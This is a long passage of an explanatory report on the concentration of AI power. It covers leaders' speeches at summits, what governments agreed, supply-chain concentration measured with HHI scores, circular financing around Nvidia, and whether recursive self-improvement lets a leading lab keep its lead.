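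All three still wanted common standards of some kind, and Hassabis and Amodei both wanted the United States to lead. Altman promised that the citizens of the free world would make the rules, but added that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow American law. He acknowledged the sovereignty of the other democracies at the table, but did not say what would happen if their rules conflicted with American law.

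That conflict had just occurred, yet nobody at the lunch mentioned the Anthropic cut-off directly, according to people familiar with the talks. Two of the three proposals would have given the leading role to the government that had ordered the cut-off. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not choose among the proposals, but said governments would lose the public's consent if they could not protect children and free speech while also advancing AI.

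### Who should act

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in New Delhi against letting a small group of states, or "the whims of a few billionaires", determine how AI develops. His proposals were mainly about people whom the technology leaves out. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also about 3% of the $100 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise that month, according to ZDNet Korea. A fund of that size could help countries use and adapt AI, but it could not enable them to compete with the leading developers.

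Türk looked mainly to governments. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that in September he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, things that AI should never be allowed to do. He chose this audience shrewdly, because the chips and the companies are in only a few countries, and an agreement among them would cover most of the industry. He also wrote to the frontier companies asking for effective safeguards. In November he said that AI plainly needs some form of regulation, since a bottle of milk has to pass tests before it reaches a shop. His office can investigate and urge others to act, but it cannot compel them.

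The United States, the most important of those countries, has refused. Around the time of Türk's November speech, Trump said in Shenzhen that the country wanted no global regulation of AI, according to Key4biz's *ONU* (2026), an Italian report.

Gates also wanted governments to take over from the companies, which he said could no longer moderate the technology alone. He told the US Congress to "get ready, get smart". He favoured strategic alignment with China, the second-largest AI producer, whereas Amodei had asked the G7 to shut the country out of the chip trade. Both men worry about concentrated power, but their policies differ because Amodei at Evian feared a hostile state with powerful AI and Gates feared that no state was in control of the technology.

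| Speaker | Who gains power | By what means | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab, 2016 | Inventors, investors, shareholders | Digital platforms | Business, governments and civil society together |
| Harari, 2018 and 2020 | Companies or states with the most data | Data, computing power and biology combined | Governments, by global cooperation |
| Fink, January 2026 | Owners of models, data and infrastructure | Returns on capital | Business leaders, by widening ownership |
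| Mensch, February | Three or four AI companies | Control over how AI is made and distributed | Left open, beyond a call to prohibit excessive influence |
| Guterres, February | A few countries and billionaires | Others' lack of skills, data and computing power | UN members and donors |
| Amodei, June | Authoritarian states, if they obtain the best AI | Economic and military use | A coalition of democracies under US leadership |
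| Hassabis, June | Technologists, if governments leave it to them | Expert knowledge | A US-led standards body with company support |
| Altman, June | AI labs, or whoever uses AI's risks as a pretext | Decisions that governments give up, limits on access | Governments, through an international forum |
| Türk, November | A handful of men | Ownership of computing power, data and infrastructure | Governments, and the companies themselves |
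| Gates, December | The heads of three AI companies | Lack of public oversight | The US Congress and other governments, with China |

Most of these speakers describe how the concentration begins, with few people owning or controlling the technology. Apart from Harari's remarks about bracelets and Türk's about infrastructure, they say little about how those people would come to rule others who object. Whom they fear shapes both the remedies they propose and the ones they leave out. The three company heads at Evian all asked governments to act, but none offered to shrink his own company or give outsiders a vote in how it is run.

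### What governments agreed to

The agreed texts contain less about the concentration of power than leaders' speeches do, because every government that signs a text must consent to it.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is about safety. It warns that people might misuse the most capable AI models or lose control of them, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It also mentions human rights, fairness and accountability, and asks developers to be open about their testing. It does not say that the ownership of AI might itself be a danger.

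The Paris statement of February 2025 came closer, listing among its priorities helping innovation in AI thrive while "avoiding market concentration". The phrase concerns competition between firms, not political or coercive power, and the statement includes no target, deadline or duty to achieve it. Even so, China, India and dozens of other states accepted a text that mentions one form of the problem. Britain and the United States, the two governments that refused to sign, gave other reasons. The British said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In his Paris speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

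At New Delhi a year later, governments addressed concentration of power by promoting wider access to AI. Their declaration came with a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which encourages states to share basic resources and support local development. This approach is closer to Guterres's concern than to Türk's. Wider access might weaken a monopoly over time, but it does not limit what whoever holds one now can do.

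The G7 leaders at Evian unanimously adopted nine statements, none specifically about AI. The closest dealt with children's safety online. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common AI standards and share security information, and that ministers would meet in September to complete the work. He said the aim was to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. The plan addresses misuse, but it would not stop one friendly government from cutting off others' access to the models.

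The G7 can act on concentration when its members want to, as it did on critical minerals at the same summit. Macron reported a declaration prompted by members' fear of over-dependence on China, which has spent more than 15 years building up its position. The annex lists 195 projects with €64 billion in joint investment. All the members share that dependence, whereas in AI the United States is the supplier and the other six are its customers. A unanimous text on dependence in AI would have needed US agreement.

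The UN has gone further on paper. It has appointed the 40 experts on its scientific panel and held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where Türk asked developers to build equality, accountability and human oversight into their systems, according to the United Nations' *GENEVA / AI SAFETY ACCOUNTABILITY* (2026). The panel and the Dialogue can only advise. Governments can break up or restrain companies under their own competition laws without a declaration, so the missing words in the summit texts do not prove that they are idle. The omission does show how little of what the speakers said about concentrated power became a promise between governments.

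### Whether these forums can speak for those without power

Many critics think the problem is the guest list. Few union leaders or human rights lawyers get the prominence that AI executives do. Business Chief counted nearly 1,000 business leaders and 65 heads of state and government at Davos in 2026. Amodei and Hassabis had a session to themselves, "The Day After AGI", on what happens once machines surpass people at almost everything. The editor of The Economist, who chaired it, likened the job to chairing a conversation between the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, according to a World Economic Forum podcast.

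Fink conceded much of this in his opening speech, when he called the absence of those most affected the "central tension" of the Forum and warned that it could not remain an echo chamber. Simon O'Connell, who runs the development organisation SNV, went to the same meeting to argue for measures such as household biogas and finance for small businesses, and felt drowned out. In *Davos demonstrated why we need to choose continuums over dichotomies*, O'Connell (2026) found the rhetoric about inclusion strong but the mechanisms for it "dangerously vague". He described a shift from "power to" and "power with" towards "power over", terms that roughly match Michael Mann's distinction between collective and distributive power. The Forum published his criticism on its own website, which counts slightly in its favour.

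The sharpest criticism of the AI summits came just before the Paris meeting, when von Thun and Nie (2025) argued in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that large technology companies were capturing the governance of AI as well as its market. They pointed to the companies' roles in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on AI and in advising on national strategies, including France's. They expected the same companies to be prominent throughout the summit and feared that it would lend respectability to a self-interested account of what AI needs. The organisers had put competition on the programme, but von Thun and Nie thought the companies' dominance should be central to the debate. They also counted Mistral among the laboratories under Big Tech's actual or de facto control, which complicates Mensch's position as the outsider.

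Their article was a forecast, and companies can attend a meeting without dictating its outcome. The Paris statement, for example, mentioned market concentration. Evian is better evidence for the critics, because the people at the lunch came from governments and AI companies, discussed threats that worry both groups, and gave hardly any attention to the subjects that would have mattered most to employees. Nusca noted that all three leading American companies stood to gain from stable rules while selling to the G7's governments, and that two of them were preparing to list on the stock market. Amodei has denied having such a motive, saying that warnings about risk are not in Anthropic's commercial interest.

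Defenders of these forums can answer that only people who hold power can agree to limit it. A conference of people threatened by AI would be more representative, but it could not get a promise from OpenAI or the White House. The companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul might never have done so together without an event that put them in front of governments and the press. Legislators can also use public statements later. After Evian, for example, any legislator who wants to regulate OpenAI can quote its chief executive's request that governments keep their responsibilities.

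Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) agrees with critics that the executives' proposal for a standards body is obviously self-serving, but recommends that the G7 accept it if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody enforces them. It also recommends that the standards cover how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give independent developers access to computing power, because purely technical standards would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". The commentary discloses that Google and Meta are donors to Brookings.

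The G7 has a precedent for enforcing commitments. In 1989 it founded the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The standards are formally recommendations, but the task force publishes a list of countries that fall short, and banks become reluctant to deal with them. A similar arrangement for AI could deter countries from breaking informal promises.

A G7 standard for AI with the same force as the task force's rules would not fully address Fink's worry about the people who never attend. It would let a few governments decide for many others, unless those others helped write it. Most of the countries that have appeared on the task force's lists had no seat when its founders wrote the rules. The UN dialogue in Geneva gives every country a chance to take part, but it cannot enforce anything, and the United States, which has the most AI companies under its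 jurisdiction, has said that it wants no global rules.

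## Why AI production gathers in a few firms and countries

A chatbot depends on a long chain of companies. A Dutch firm builds the machines that print circuits on chips, a Taiwanese firm makes the chips to an American firm's design, a cloud company runs them in data centres, a developer trains the model, and often another company sells the application. The argument about concentrated power starts from the claim that very few firms and countries can produce AI, which is nearly true for some links in this chain and wrong for others.

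### Fixed costs and the size of firms

A fixed cost is money a producer must spend however much it sells. Training a model is a fixed cost. Answering customers' questions is a variable cost, because every answer uses chips and electricity. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of units sold and c the cost of supplying each unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving one customer for a year costs $20. A developer with 100 million customers spends $10 per customer on training, or $30 per customer in total. A rival with 10 million customers spends $100 per customer on training, or $120 in total. If both charge $40 a year, the large developer makes a profit of $1 billion and the small one loses $800 million, even if their models are equally good.

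If the training cost doubles, the two averages become $40 and $220, so small developers find it harder to keep up as each generation of models becomes more expensive. But the advantage of size shrinks as a developer grows. Growing from 100 million customers to a billion would save the large developer only another $9 per customer, so a market of 400 million customers could support four developers with equal costs. A high variable cost also narrows the gap. If serving a customer cost $200, the averages would be $210 and $300, making the small developer's costs 43% higher, compared with four times as high in the original example. AI models cost more to run than ordinary software, so fixed costs are a better explanation for having a few large developers than for having only one.

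### One index for the whole chain

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal-sized firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

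In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) applied this index to most of the AI supply chain. The figures were current in July 2026 and came from market-research firms, industry bodies, the US Geological Survey and OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu labels each figure by how directly it was observed, because an official count of mineral output is more trustworthy than an estimate of computing capacity based on cloud revenue.

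| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 | Country |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | Firm |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | Firm |
| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Firm |
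| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | Firm |
| Use of AI models | Top firm, 19% | About 1,150 | Firm |

The AI industry becomes more concentrated further upstream, from the models towards the machines and materials needed to make chips. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

The scores from models up to chip-printing machines can be compared because they all use firms' shares. The mineral scores use countries' shares, and a country can contain many competing producers. Models also look concentrated when Akimitsu sorts them by country, with a score of 5,539 for 2026, though that covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in the sample and American ones 41%, which gives a score of about 4,000, still more than twice the American threshold.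 Much of the gap between models and minerals therefore comes from comparing firms with countries.

### Machines, factories and chip designs

The most advanced AI chips have circuits too fine for older machines to print economically, so chipmakers use extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography business, abandoned the method. ASML needed about two decades to make it work, and in 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company to help pay for the research. A new entrant would have to repeat that work, find suppliers of extremely precise mirrors and lasers, and persuade a chipmaker to risk a factory on an unproven machine.

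Manufacturing also has high fixed costs, since a leading factory costs more than $20 billion. Samsung and Intel have the money and machines, yet Taiwan has 92% of the most advanced logic chip manufacturing, according to Akimitsu. That figure goes back to a 2021 report and may now be too high, because TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Experience also matters, because engineers find the causes of faulty chips by making millions of them. The firm with the most output therefore tends to have the lowest cost per working chip, which brings it more orders. TSMC is also by far the largest provider of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working part. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory.

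A chip designer needs no factory, so its fixed costs are much lower. Even so, Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips. Akimitsu had no full breakdown for this market, but Nvidia's share alone would give a score of 7,396. Nvidia's main protection is CUDA, the software platform that programmers have used to write AI code for nearly twenty years. A customer who changes chips may have to rewrite and retest much of its code.

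That protection is weakest against the largest customers, who can afford to design their own chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), an announcement by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Google's own chips have almost as much computing power as 4 million of Nvidia's widely used H100s, or about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia therefore cannot have supplied 86% of the total, though it may have that share of the chips sold on the open market.

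Further up the supply chain, the barriers are less technical. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, but gallium is not rare. It occurs in aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Investors hesitate to build a new plant because the established producer could cut its price until the plant failed. China also refines 79% of the world's cobalt, though it has only about 1% of the reserves.

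Akimitsu also explains why a monopoly over a cheap material can matter. Raising the price of an input adds little to the cost of a product if the input is a small share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add 0.1% to the total. A gallium producer could earn little by raising the price, but it could stop chip production altogether by refusing to sell. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

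### Cloud companies and the 70% figure

Cloud companies own data centres and rent out computing power. The barriers to entry are the cost of buildings and chips and, increasingly, access to electricity. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, so companies that secured power early can expand while others wait.

In November 2026, Volker Türk said that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Straits Times gave no source for his claim, but the figure almost certainly comes from Epoch AI, whose April 2026 announcement used nearly the same words and named the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that their combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, though it gave the share as "about two-thirds"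 in a newsletter. Türk's figure was therefore almost a year old when he used it.

Epoch AI counted specialised AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, leaving out the chips in phones, laptops and ordinary servers. It converted each type into H100 equivalents by comparing maximum speeds in one kind of low-precision arithmetic, which does not always match performance in real work. It used company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to work out who owned the chips. The count omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those that smugglers bring into China, but neither omission is likely to change the overall result.

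Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. Five companies own about 70% of the world total, with Google alone holding about 25%. If the other four divided their combined 46% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI. Because none is larger than Google, even the most uneven split would contribute only about 1,700, and all other owners are too small to add much. But all five companies are American, so their combined share alone gives a score above 5,000 by country. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, though they can also rent computing power abroad.

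Owning chips also differs from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, while Google rents much of its own to customers and Meta uses some of its chips to recommend posts and videos. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. If the 70% figure is the evidence for Türk's "handful of men", those men would be the heads of the five owners. Two of the three men Bill Gates named, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, run companies that rent from those owners. Long contracts and multiple suppliers give such companies some protection, but they could not quickly replace Microsoft or Amazon.

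Governments and universities have fallen behind companies in AI computing capacity. The private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public capacity also grew, but much more slowly. A regulator or academic who wants to test a frontier model independently may therefore have to rent computers from a company with an interest in the result.

### Competition among models and applications

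A developer needs computing power, data and skilled researchers to build a frontier model. Computing power is the hardest to get, because the developer must pay for training before it knows whether the model will sell. Much of the training data comes from the public internet, so rivals can collect it too, although a developer with many users also learns from how they use its products. Researchers can leave and start rival companies, as some at OpenAI did when they founded Anthropic.

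There is real competition at this stage. About a dozen suppliers had significant shares of the traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026. The largest had 19%, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. But OpenRouter's customers are software developers who chose a service that makes switching models easy. The figures exclude the many people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that sign contracts with a single supplier, so the true market is probably more concentrated than a score of 1,150 suggests. Akimitsu also gives a score of about 490, based on how many frontier models each organisation released in 2025, but this method counts a little-used model the same as one with hundreds of millions of users. How much the competition matters also depends on how far the cheaper models lag behind the best ones.

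Applications have the lowest fixed costs. A few programmers can rent a model, pay for each request and sell a tool for dentists or property lawyers without training a model themselves. Competition is therefore strong, as the World Economic Forum noted. Reaching customers is harder. Microsoft can add AI to office programs that millions of people already use, while a start-up has to persuade each business to try a new product.

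Even when many firms compete to make applications, they depend on model developers, which can raise prices, copy a successful application or refuse to serve a rival. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of an essential input to shut out competitors. A company has more opportunities to do this when it works at several stages of production. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. It also supplies computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's.

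### Suppliers that finance their customers

Investment also ties the stages together. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker records $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory, though no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, called this "circular financing" in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. He said that chipmakers and the largest cloud companies had put more than $100 billion into AI laboratories and cloud start-ups, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The sums are small for the investors but "critical for the smaller firms" that receive them.

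Other counts are larger because they include loans and more kinds of deals. The Indian Express' *As Jensen Huang leaves Nvidia, what really is the threat* reports that the International Monetary Fund examined 14 such transactions since 2023. These provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises to buy around $1.4 trillion in services and chips.

Nvidia is at the centre of many of these deals. By August 2026 it had invested $70 billion in AI companies and given $230 billion in financial guarantees, according to Bank of America estimates cited in *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026). A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else cannot, so Nvidia has not spent that money and may never have to. One guarantee, for up to $105 billion, helps OpenAI lease a data centre in Ohio. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI,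 whose finance chief has said that the company uses the money it raises mainly to buy Nvidia's chips, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips. Toyo Keizai's *〈エヌビディア経済圏の申し子〉コアウィーブ好調決算でも拭えぬ資金循環の先行き懸念* explains that Nvidia supports the company directly with investment and guarantees, and indirectly by funding laboratories that need to rent chips. CoreWeave is still vulnerable because two customers provided 54% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

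Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, warned that one company was becoming "the de facto bank of AI". According to The Tribune, she wrote on X that this made real demand hard to distinguish from demand the industry itself had funded, though it was not necessarily fraud. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, had defended the company's investments as a way to earn returns and strengthen the wider industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's $750 billion AI deals spark AI bubble fears*.

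Nvidia's financing could reduce concentration or increase it. Without Nvidia's money, CoreWeave might be too small to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, so the financing has added competitors in the cloud market. But it also gives Nvidia influence over which companies grow, and a company that depends on Nvidia's guarantee has a strong reason not to buy from Nvidia's rivals. A downturn would hit the dependent firms first, and analysts already expected lenders to favour the large, established cloud companies after Huang's departure. A collapse in AI investment could therefore leave the industry smaller but more concentrated.

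### Barr on who captures the gains

At Yale, four days before the Milan speech, Barr described two ways AI could affect inequality. In one, competition turns AI into a cheap product that gives small businesses skills and information they could not otherwise afford. In the other, a few AI firms dominate and keep most of the returns, and the wealth of their managers and owners "will surge", according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026) noted that he was speaking for himself and not making a forecast.

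Barr's case for the second future begins with economies of scale, in which average cost falls as output grows, and economies of scope, in which one investment serves several products. A single model can write code, translate contracts and answer customers, so its owner can spread the training cost over all three businesses. Barr said the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

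He also feared that concentration would spread to the industries that use AI, as large businesses invested in advanced systems and smaller ones lost market share. This could happen even if AI stayed cheap, because reorganising a business around it is another fixed cost. A supermarket chain and a corner shop might pay the same price per request, but the chain can spread the cost of reorganising over far more sales.

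According to Barr, workers received 52.8% of US national income in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, compared with 60% to 65% between the Second World War and 2001. These figures show a shift of income from workers to owners, but they do not establish that AI caused it, since the decline started two decades before ChatGPT. Barr attributed the decline to technology, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power, and said that measurement problems explained part of it. He warned about what would happen if AI firms stopped competing, but acknowledged that "vigorous competition among the AI firms so far" had kept access fairly broad and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models.

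### From market share to political control

ASML has the highest possible score on Akimitsu's index, but it cannot choose all its customers, because the Dutch government must license its exports and has not let it ship its most advanced type of machine to China. Monopolies at successive stages of a supply chain can also limit one another, provided they do not have the same owner. TSMC could not make the latest chips without ASML's machines, and ASML would lose one of its biggest customers if TSMC stopped buying them.

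A large market share may not even bring much economic power. The economist Carl Shapiro, whose warning Akimitsu repeats, points out that a firm can win customers by being better, yet may be unable to raise prices because new firms would enter the market or because its buyers are powerful. Google and Amazon, for example, are powerful buyers of Nvidia's chips that also design their own.

Still, economic power can help a company gain political power. Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a firm the money to influence politics and a reason to do so, since friendly rules protect its profits. Those profits then pay for more influence. This loop is plausible for AI, where a few rich companies have much to gain or lose from new laws. But politicians can refuse a donor and competition authorities can act against a firm, and high market shares don't show whether they will.

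A company might also threaten to withdraw a service that a government or hospital system cannot do without. This would be closer to coercion, but the company's home state could order it to keep providing the service, or to stop, as the American government in effect did with Anthropic in June.

States can turn a dominant share of production into power over others more easily than firms can, because they can order companies on their territory to stop selling. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the chokepoint effect. China's gallium ban and the American limits on chip exports are both examples. Farrell and Newman also describe a "panopticon" effect, in which a state gathers information from the networks that run through its territory. A country's share of production is therefore a better indication of political power than a firm's share, though a state can weaken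 this power by using it. Since China's export controls began in 2023, companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. None of the projects requires a new mine.

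## Whether a lead in AI lasts

Today's frontier AI companies could lose their lead, as Nikon and Canon lost theirs to ASML. People who expect AI to concentrate power argue that AI is different because a company can use today's AI to build the next generation.

### How a lead could compound

A developer with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. The improvements go into the next model, which then does the same work better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and an extreme version an intelligence explosion. A rival with a weaker model gets less help, improves more slowly and falls further behind.

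*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. But if every laboratory automates its research at the same time, none gains on the others. Automating research produces a lasting lead only if one developer starts earlier, has better models or can run more copies of them.

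MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that automated research would speed up technology in general, and point out that accelerating growth widens the gap between a leader and a follower, even if the follower later makes all the same progress. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. By the estimates they cite, each year the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms make it three times as effective, and improvements made after training add another factor of three. Once AI does much of the world's research, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's pace, and they think a century of progress in under a decade is likely.

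### A toy model of accelerating growth

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the size of two economies, not with AI capability. Suppose that the size of an economy at time t is

E(t) = e^(t^n)

where e is about 2.718. If n = 1, the economy multiplies by e in every period, which is ordinary exponential growth. If n is greater than 1, the growth rate itself rises. Now let a follower move along the same curve one period late. When the leader is at t, the follower is at t − 1, and the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

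R = e^(t^n − (t − 1)^n)

With n = 1 the exponent is always 1, so the leader stays about 2.7 times as large. With n = 2 the exponent is 2t − 1, which keeps rising.

| Leader's time | Follower's time | Ratio if growth slows (n = ½) | Ratio if growth is steady (n = 1) | Ratio if growth accelerates (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 148 |
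| 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1,097 |

(MacAskill and Moorhouse use the follower's time, so they give the ratios of about 20 and 150 for t = 1 and t = 2. The case of slowing growth is an addition to their example.)

The follower is exactly one period behind in every column, and the columns differ only in how much growth happens in that period. Most of the evidence on catching up measures a follower's lag in months, so it could miss a gap in ability that grows while the lag stays at four months.

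Choosing n = 2 assumes the acceleration, so the example cannot show that it will happen. The acceleration also has to continue. If shortages of energy or chips slowed growth, the leader would slow down first and the follower would narrow the gap.

The result also depends on the follower learning nothing from the leader. Imitation would shorten the lag, but to hold the ratio at 2.7 when n = 2, the follower would have to keep shortening it, from a whole period to about 0.27 of a period by the time the leader reaches t = 2, and to 0.17 by t = 3. Unless an embargo prevented it, trade could help, since a follower that buys the leader's machines or attracts its investment can skip some of the steps the leader had to take.

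A follower might also grow more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, which would widen the gap even without accelerating growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year instead of about 3% from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

### What rivals can copy

AI developers learn from one another through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A rival that stole the leader's model parameters would catch up immediately, but it would still need chips to run the model and would fall behind again unless its research matched the leader's. If the leader sells access to its best model, rivals get much of the same help with their own research, and the leader keeps an advantage only during the months when it uses a new model privately.

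Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies like these could try to close the gap in three ways.

- They could invent better methods themselves. Scarcity may push them towards risky ideas that save computing power, but testing ideas also takes computing power, and the richest laboratories pay more for talent.
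- They could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy their rivals too.
- They could train on the output of a leader's model, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

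Distillation is the most promising of these, because it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. However, small models cannot absorb everything a large one can do, and distillation requires access to the leader's model. Fast Company Middle East reported that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods, which nobody could do to a model that Google kept to itself. A company that held back all of its most capable models for safety, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, would therefore make its lead last longer, even if unintentionally.

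Epoch AI concludes that chips matter more than cleverness for competing at the frontier. It also warns that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best AI for their own research, which could widen their lead in capability even if their lead in chips stayed the same.

### Turnover at the top

The record so far shows few signs of a runaway leader. Epoch AI combines results from over 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has measured how long each leading model stayed first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for 100 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

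These figures make leads look shorter than they were, because they track how long each model led rather than each company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also had the top model from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

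OpenAI did not pull away during that year, however. After it retook first place in December 2025, its best model was 1.3 points ahead of Google's. In June 2026 it was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's, far less than the uncertainty in either score. By September, Anthropic led the separate index from Artificial Analysis. If AI-assisted research had already given the leader a decisive advantage, its margin should have grown. But the evidence covers only models that developers had released or at least tested in public, and a company could have a larger lead with an unannounced model.

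Every company that has held the lead owns or rents enormous amounts of computing power. The turnover therefore shows competition within a small group, but it shows little about whether anyone outside the group could join.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a better test of that, because anyone with enough chips can run them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This criterion was lenient, since an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in as few as 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

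An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. More recent estimates for single skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber tasks, published in October. The tests differ, so these results don't prove that the lag is growing. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter lag using the Artificial Analysis index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

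The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading laboratories also do not always release their best models.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, draws a useful distinction between looking backward and looking forward. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind a leader that gains 2 points a month. Looking backward, it is four months behind. If it gains only 1 point a month, it will need eight months to reach today's frontier, and the leader will have moved on by then. Epoch AI's four months is a backward-looking figure, so it does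 not tell us how quickly followers will catch up.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI depend on the skill being measured. In May 2026, Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important tests. Both accounts could be right, since a model can catch up on common tests before it catches up in hacking. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

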